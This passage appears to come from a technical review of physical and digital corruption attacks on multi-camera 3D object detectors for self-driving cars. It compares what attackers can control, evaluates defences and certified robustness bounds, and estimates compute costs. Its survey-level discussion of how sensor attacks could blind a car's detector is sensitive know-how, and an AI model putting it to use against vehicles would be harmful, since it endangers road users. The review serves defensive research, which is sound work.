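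Electromagnetic interference can also cause stripes. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025), it adds rainbow-like strips to images and reduces the accuracy of several object detectors. Again, the interference adds a pattern to the image rather than shifting all its colours evenly.

### What a physical attacker can control

The table compares the settings in the digital attack with those in the physical experiments.

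| Experiment | What the attacker chooses | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, blur | Angle and weights of the smear, 12 settings | Six, each set separately |
| Wang and colleagues, colour | Hue, saturation and brightness, 18 settings | Six, each set separately |
| Guo and colleagues, moving camera | Direction and distance of the movement | One |
| Ji and colleagues | Four false movements | One |
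| Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues | Frequency of the sound | One |
| Sayles and colleagues | Colour sequence of a light | One |

None of the physical experiments produced a different chosen corruption in each of several cameras. Sound near a car would probably reach more than one camera, and identical cameras might respond similarly, so to give each camera its own blur, an attacker would need a way to disturb one without affecting its neighbours. To match the frame-by-frame search, the attacker would also have to change every setting twice a second, whereas Ji and colleagues held their settings for five seconds.

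An attack on one camera could lower the 3D benchmark scores only partly. A camera with a 70-degree view covers about a fifth of the surroundings. If objects were spread evenly and the attack affected only that view, a complete failure there would lower the detector's mAP by about a fifth, whereas scores in the digital experiments were near zero. But mAP is a poor measure of the danger from such an attack, because a car could crash if its detector missed one vehicle straight ahead.

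In other respects the physical attacker has more freedom. Wang and colleagues' blur is always a straight smear of fixed length. A physical attacker can use false movements to produce circular and radial smears as well, and can vary their strength. A physical attack might therefore reduce the detector's scores further than the digital attack does.

### Physical tests on multi-camera 3D detectors

No one seems to have published a physical test of induced blur or colour change on a multi-camera 3D detector. *SABER* (2025) surveys attacks on camera-based 3D detectors and lists changed pixels, patches, posters on the road and artificial vehicles inserted into images, but no attack that disturbs the camera. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that earlier teams had tested acoustic and electromagnetic attacks only on detectors that process single frames. The 2026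 study covers systems that track objects through video, but these systems work in 2D and the sensor attacks are simulated.

In the closest physical test, Lyu and colleagues photographed a camouflaged Audi with a six-camera rig. However, the camouflage changes the car's appearance, not how the cameras record it. A single texture also covers the car from every angle, so the attacker doesn't have to coordinate effects across six cameras.

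*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) presents posters that look like road surface but make a detector report a vehicle that isn't there. On nuScenes images, the posters made a version of BEVDet report a false object within 2 metres in 62.6% of attempts, compared with 8.0% for random posters and 30.4% for pictures of real vehicles. The physical test used a single front camera and a detector trained for it, so it didn't show whether the posters fool multi-camera detectors such as BEVDet on real roads.

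Researchers could narrow this gap without attacking a car by recording the blurs that real cameras produce when something shakes them or misleads their stabilisers, then applying those blurs to nuScenes images. One test would corrupt a single camera, and another would apply one shared movement to all six. Comparing a search over the recorded blurs with random draws from them, using the same number of detector runs for each, would show how much harm an attacker could add by choosing the blur.

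## Whether existing defences help

A developer whose detector fails under an optimised corruption could retrain it, replace its image network or repair its features while the car is driving. Researchers have tested all three defences on BEV detectors, but apparently never against an optimised shift, colour change or motion blur.

### Repairing the map with earlier frames

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, add a repair step between the BEV map and the part of the detector that finds the boxes. One network takes the previous map and the car's movement and predicts the current map. Another network searches the map built from the current, possibly damaged images for information that fits this prediction:

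repaired map = prediction + α × (matching information from the current map)

The network learns to set α between 0 and 1, so it can rely mostly on the prediction when the current images are bad.

The team trained the repair step on fog, bright light, lost frames and two kinds of gradient-based pixel noise. They also tested it on five disturbances it hadn't seen: snow, darkness, crashed cameras, random noise and another gradient-based attack. On the base BEVFormer, it raised the average NDS from 0.338 to 0.511 for the familiar disturbances and from 0.279 to 0.508 for the new ones. With the repair step, the NDS on clean data was only slightly higher, at 0.533. The repair step slowed the detector from 2.7 to 2.4 frames per second.

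Most of this protection comes from earlier frames. When BEVFormer marked which parts of the map contain vehicles, the prediction alone reached 91% of the full method's score without using the current images. Zhuo and colleagues don't say whether the previous frame was clean in their main tests. In a separate test, they corrupted every frame for 50 steps, and the score fell by at most about 2%. Such a small drop is hard to explain for crashed cameras, where up to four of the six images were black, because earlier frames can't show a car that first appears in a missing view unless different cameras failed in each frame.

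One of the baselines also looks too weak. In this study, darkness lowered the NDS of BEVFusion, which combines cameras with LiDAR, from 0.709 to 0.528, and the repair step raised it to 0.703. In the RoboBEV benchmark by Xie and colleagues, darkness lowered it only from 0.714 to 0.679. Much of the apparent gain on this detector may therefore come from the low starting point.

The results on pixel noise depend on how the team computed the gradients, which the paper doesn't explain. If they used the detector without its repair step, they designed the noise for a different model from the one they tested. With the repair step, Lift-Splat-Shoot, an older depth-based model, scored 31.5 under the gradient attack PGD and 28.4 under bright light. An attack designed for the repaired model should have lowered the score more than bright light did, which suggests that the team left out the repair step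 when computing the gradients.

Zhuo and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' attack, which they describe as "object swapping", but they didn't test it. They didn't test motion blur or shifted images either. A constant shift could be especially difficult for this defence because it displaces the previous map in the same way as the current one, so the prediction would agree with the wrong positions.

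### Averaging retrained copies

The method in *Sparse Recovery Bird's-Eye View Model Soup for Robust Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* changes only a detector's weights, so it doesn't slow the detector down. The researchers started with a trained Fast-BEV and marked the smallest 20% of the weights in each layer. They made three copies, set a random part of the marked weights to zero in each, and retrained the copies on clean images for a few epochs (passes through the training data), letting the zeroed weights grow back. They then averaged the three copies into one model. The copies are meant to recover differently, so that averaging cancels some of their individual weaknesses.

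The headline gain of 33.8% comes from one test, at the heaviest of three levels of random noise, where NDS rose from 0.077 to 0.103. mAP rose only from 0.017 to 0.018, so the model found hardly any more objects. Nearly all of the gain came from the terms in NDS that measure box quality. On a larger version of Fast-BEV, NDS in the same test improved by only 6.6%, from 0.151 to 0.161.

The smaller model's average NDS over all 17 corruption settings rose from 0.323 to 0.333, while its clean score rose from 0.411 to 0.417. It therefore kept 80% of its clean score under corruption, up from 79%. The paper doesn't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so it is unclear whether this small gain would recur.

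The test settings also leave out most of what Wang and colleagues' attack can do. The blur spreads evenly in all directions, the brightness only increases, there is no shift or change of hue, and all six cameras receive the same corruption. A gain of 0.01 under these fixed settings is weak evidence that the averaged model would withstand a search that can choose among many harmful settings, since it may still fail completely at some of them.

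### A sturdier image network

Xie and colleagues replaced BEVDet's image network with CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures. Freezing CLIP and training the rest of the detector lowered the NDS on clean data from 0.350 to 0.222. Training everything together hardly improved robustness. Training the rest of the detector first, with CLIP frozen, and then fine-tuning the whole model worked best.

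The table compares this version with the original network, with and without training on RoboBEV's corruptions. The last column is the mean resilience rate (mRR).

| Image network | Trained on corruptions | Clean NDS | Motion blur | Dark | mRR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0.350 | 0.215 | 0.141 | 58.5 |
| CLIP | No | 0.371 | 0.228 | 0.151 | 61.2 |
| Original | Yes | 0.333 | 0.312 | 0.260 | 82.1 |
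| CLIP | Yes | 0.367 | 0.348 | 0.292 | 84.3 |

CLIP raises the scores mainly by making the detector better overall. Under motion blur, BEVDet keeps 61% of its clean NDS with either CLIP or the original network. Training on the corruptions raises that share to about 94%, but it doesn't help with missing cameras, where the original network's score fell from 0.231 to 0.227.

These tests used the same types of corruption as the training, at fixed severities. They don't show whether the detector would withstand the worst combination of blur angles across six cameras, and neither the training nor the tests included shifted images. Still, a BEVDet trained on corruptions would be a good first target for an optimised attack. If a detector that keeps 94% of its score under random blur scored exactly zero under the attack, a fault in the attack code would become a more likely explanation for BEVDet's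 published zeros.

### Fine-tuning on a known attack

Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned each detector on 500 simulated samples of their camouflaged car, generated with camera arrangements that differed from those in the test. The camouflage was optimised, but it is not a natural corruption. The table gives the average precision for the car in the simulator.

| BEVFormer version | Normal paint | Camouflage | Camouflage, after fine-tuning | Share of the loss recovered (%) |
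|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 | 99 |
| Small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 | 44 |
| Tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 | 26 |
| Base, also labels the map | 0.750 | 0.329 | 0.683 | 84 |
| Small, also labels the map | 0.634 | 0.331 | 0.599 | 88 |

The base version recovered almost completely. Fine-tuning the same detector on 500 simulated samples without camouflage raised its score on the camouflaged car from 0.080 to 0.191, so adaptation to the simulator explains only a small part of the recovery.

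But the test used the same camouflage as the training, so the detectors may have learned only to recognise that one paint job. Lyu and colleagues don't report optimising a new camouflage against the fine-tuned detectors, which would show whether they had become harder to fool. They also don't report how well the fine-tuned detectors find a car in normal paint.

The team also tried simpler defences. Strong smoothing of the camera images raised the base version's score on the camouflaged car from 0.191 to 0.283 and barely lowered its score on the car in normal paint. JPEG compression made the camouflage more effective, lowering the score to between 0.113 and 0.150. Smoothing can help against camouflage because it removes fine patterns, but a shifted or darkened image has no added pattern to remove, and smoothing a blurred image blurs it further.

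### Attacking the defended detector

A defence can fix the failure that a search found but leave the detector vulnerable to another. Suppose a detector fails when one camera's image is blurred at an angle of 40 degrees, and retraining fixes this but makes the detector fail at 70 degrees. The defence would appear to work if tested only on the old blur, although the worst case is just as bad as before. Testing a defence therefore requires optimising the corruption again, this time against the defended detector.

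The test would use the same frames, bounds and number of queries for the detector with and without its defence. Each version needs three scores:

- its score on clean images;
- its score under the corruptions that a search found on the undefended detector;
- its score under the corruptions that a new search finds on that version itself.

For the undefended detector, the last two scores come from the same search. If the defended detector does well on the old corruptions but poorly on the new ones, the defence has mainly changed which corruptions are worst for the detector. A random search with the same budget should accompany each run, because a defence might make the search algorithm less effective without removing the harmful settings.

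Wang and colleagues' method is suited to testing defences because it needs no gradients. Some defences make gradients uninformative, which can defeat a gradient-based attack even though the detector is still easy to fool. A black-box search uses only the final boxes, so it tests the repair step and the detector as one unit.

RESBev's output depends on the previous frame, so testing it would require changing the search to corrupt a whole sequence and add up the harm over all its frames. If the search corrupted only one frame, the detector would always have a clean map to fall back on, which it wouldn't have during a lasting fault.

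The basic test is feasible. Testing three corruptions on each of the roughly 80 validation frames of nuScenes-mini, with 2,500 queries per corruption, requires about 600,000 detector runs. That would take about three days on one graphics card at the 2.4 frames per second that Zhuo and colleagues measured with their repair step. Optimising over sequences would multiply the running time by the number of frames in each sequence, unless the same corruption were used for the whole sequence.

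### The cost of training on optimised corruptions

Training takes far more queries than testing. The nuScenes training set has 28,130 annotated frames, so searching for the worst corruption of each frame with 2,500 queries takes about 70 million detector runs for a single type of corruption. At 2.7 frames per second, the base BEVFormer would need about 300 days. The worst corruptions change as training changes the weights, so the developer would have to repeat the search in every epoch.

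A faster detector would make the experiment more practical. Fast-BEV can reach 52.6 frames per second, according to the model soup paper. That speed would cut the search to about 15 days per epoch. Another option is to search only a small set of frames, as Lyu and colleagues did with 500 samples. For the base BEVFormer, 500 frames would take about five days per round, but a detector could more easily memorise so few examples.

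A developer could also use a weaker search during training, such as trying ten random settings per frame and training on the worst. This takes 281,300 runs per epoch, or about 29 hours for the base BEVFormer. It might provide much of the benefit, because random search accounted for most of the matches that PETR lost in the comparison of search methods.

Using gradients may be even more efficient, because the developer has the detector's weights and the formulas for colour, blur and shift are simple enough to differentiate. One backward pass through the network then shows how to change all 12 to 24 settings at once, so ten or twenty steps per frame might be enough. The developer could keep the slower black-box search for the final test, as an independent check.

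Training is a limited defence against geometric shifts. If the calibration stays the same, the detector could learn to correct its directions only from clues in the images, such as the height of the horizon or objects visible in two neighbouring cameras. Measuring the shift and updating the calibration would address the cause more directly.

### What certified bounds prove

A search can miss the worst setting no matter how many queries it uses. A certified bound proves that no setting in a stated range causes a failure. For example, it could prove that rotating a given image by up to 10 degrees, or changing its brightness by up to 0.1, doesn't change the label a classifier assigns. The proof doesn't cover larger changes or unchecked images.

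Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain such a proof. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and combines the classifier's answers for them. A small change to the image can shift the combined answer only by a limited amount, which gives the bound. The proof applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the original one.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, extended this approach to 3D detection. They divide the range of a change, such as the angle of the car ahead, into small steps and run the detector on noisy images at each step. For a detector that uses only a camera and reports the median of its noisy outputs, the guarantee comes from a lower percentile:

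guaranteed percentile = Φ(−M / σ)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, M limits how far the image can be from the nearest tested step, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If M equals σ, the result is the 16th percentile, so the detector's confidence is guaranteed to be at least the lowest 16th-percentile confidence found at any step. The guarantee relies on an assumption about how images change between steps, which the team checked by experiment but didn't prove.

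The tests of the method used the CARLA simulator, with 62 scenes of a rotated car and 62 of a car at different distances. One of the detectors was MonoCon, which uses a single camera. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the smoothed MonoCon detects the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, and in which its box overlaps the true one by at least half. The "tested" columns show the worst result found in a fine search, and the "certified" columns show what the method can prove.

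| Change to the car ahead | Detected, tested | Detected, certified | Box correct, tested | Box correct, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 10 degrees | 80.7 | 75.8 | 82.3 | 0 |
| Rotation up to 30 degrees | 80.7 | 75.8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Distance of 10 to 11 metres | 66.1 | 64.5 | 77.4 | 41.9 |
| Distance of 10 to 15 metres | 27.4 | 27.4 | 1.6 | 0 |

The bounds on detection are close to the tested results, but the bounds on position are much weaker. For rotations up to 10 degrees, the search found no inaccurate bounding box in 82% of the scenes, yet the method couldn't rule one out in any of them. A detector for driving must also get the position right, because knowing that a car is somewhere ahead isn't enough to brake in time.

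Huang and colleagues rotate or move an object in front of the camera, whereas Wang and colleagues corrupt the camera's image. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) covers rotation, shearing, twisting and tapering, but only for models that take 3D points rather than camera images. There seems to be no certified bound for a multi-camera BEV detector under shifts, colour changes or motion blur.

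The number of settings in the BEV attack is a major obstacle to extending COMMIT's grid to it. COMMIT used 600,000 noisy samples to certify a single setting, rotation up to 30 degrees, on images of only 64 by 87 pixels. Even if all six cameras shared the same blur, taking 100 steps each for its angle and direction would give a grid of 10,000 points. With 1,000 noisy samples per point, the base BEVFormer would need about 43 days for a single frame.
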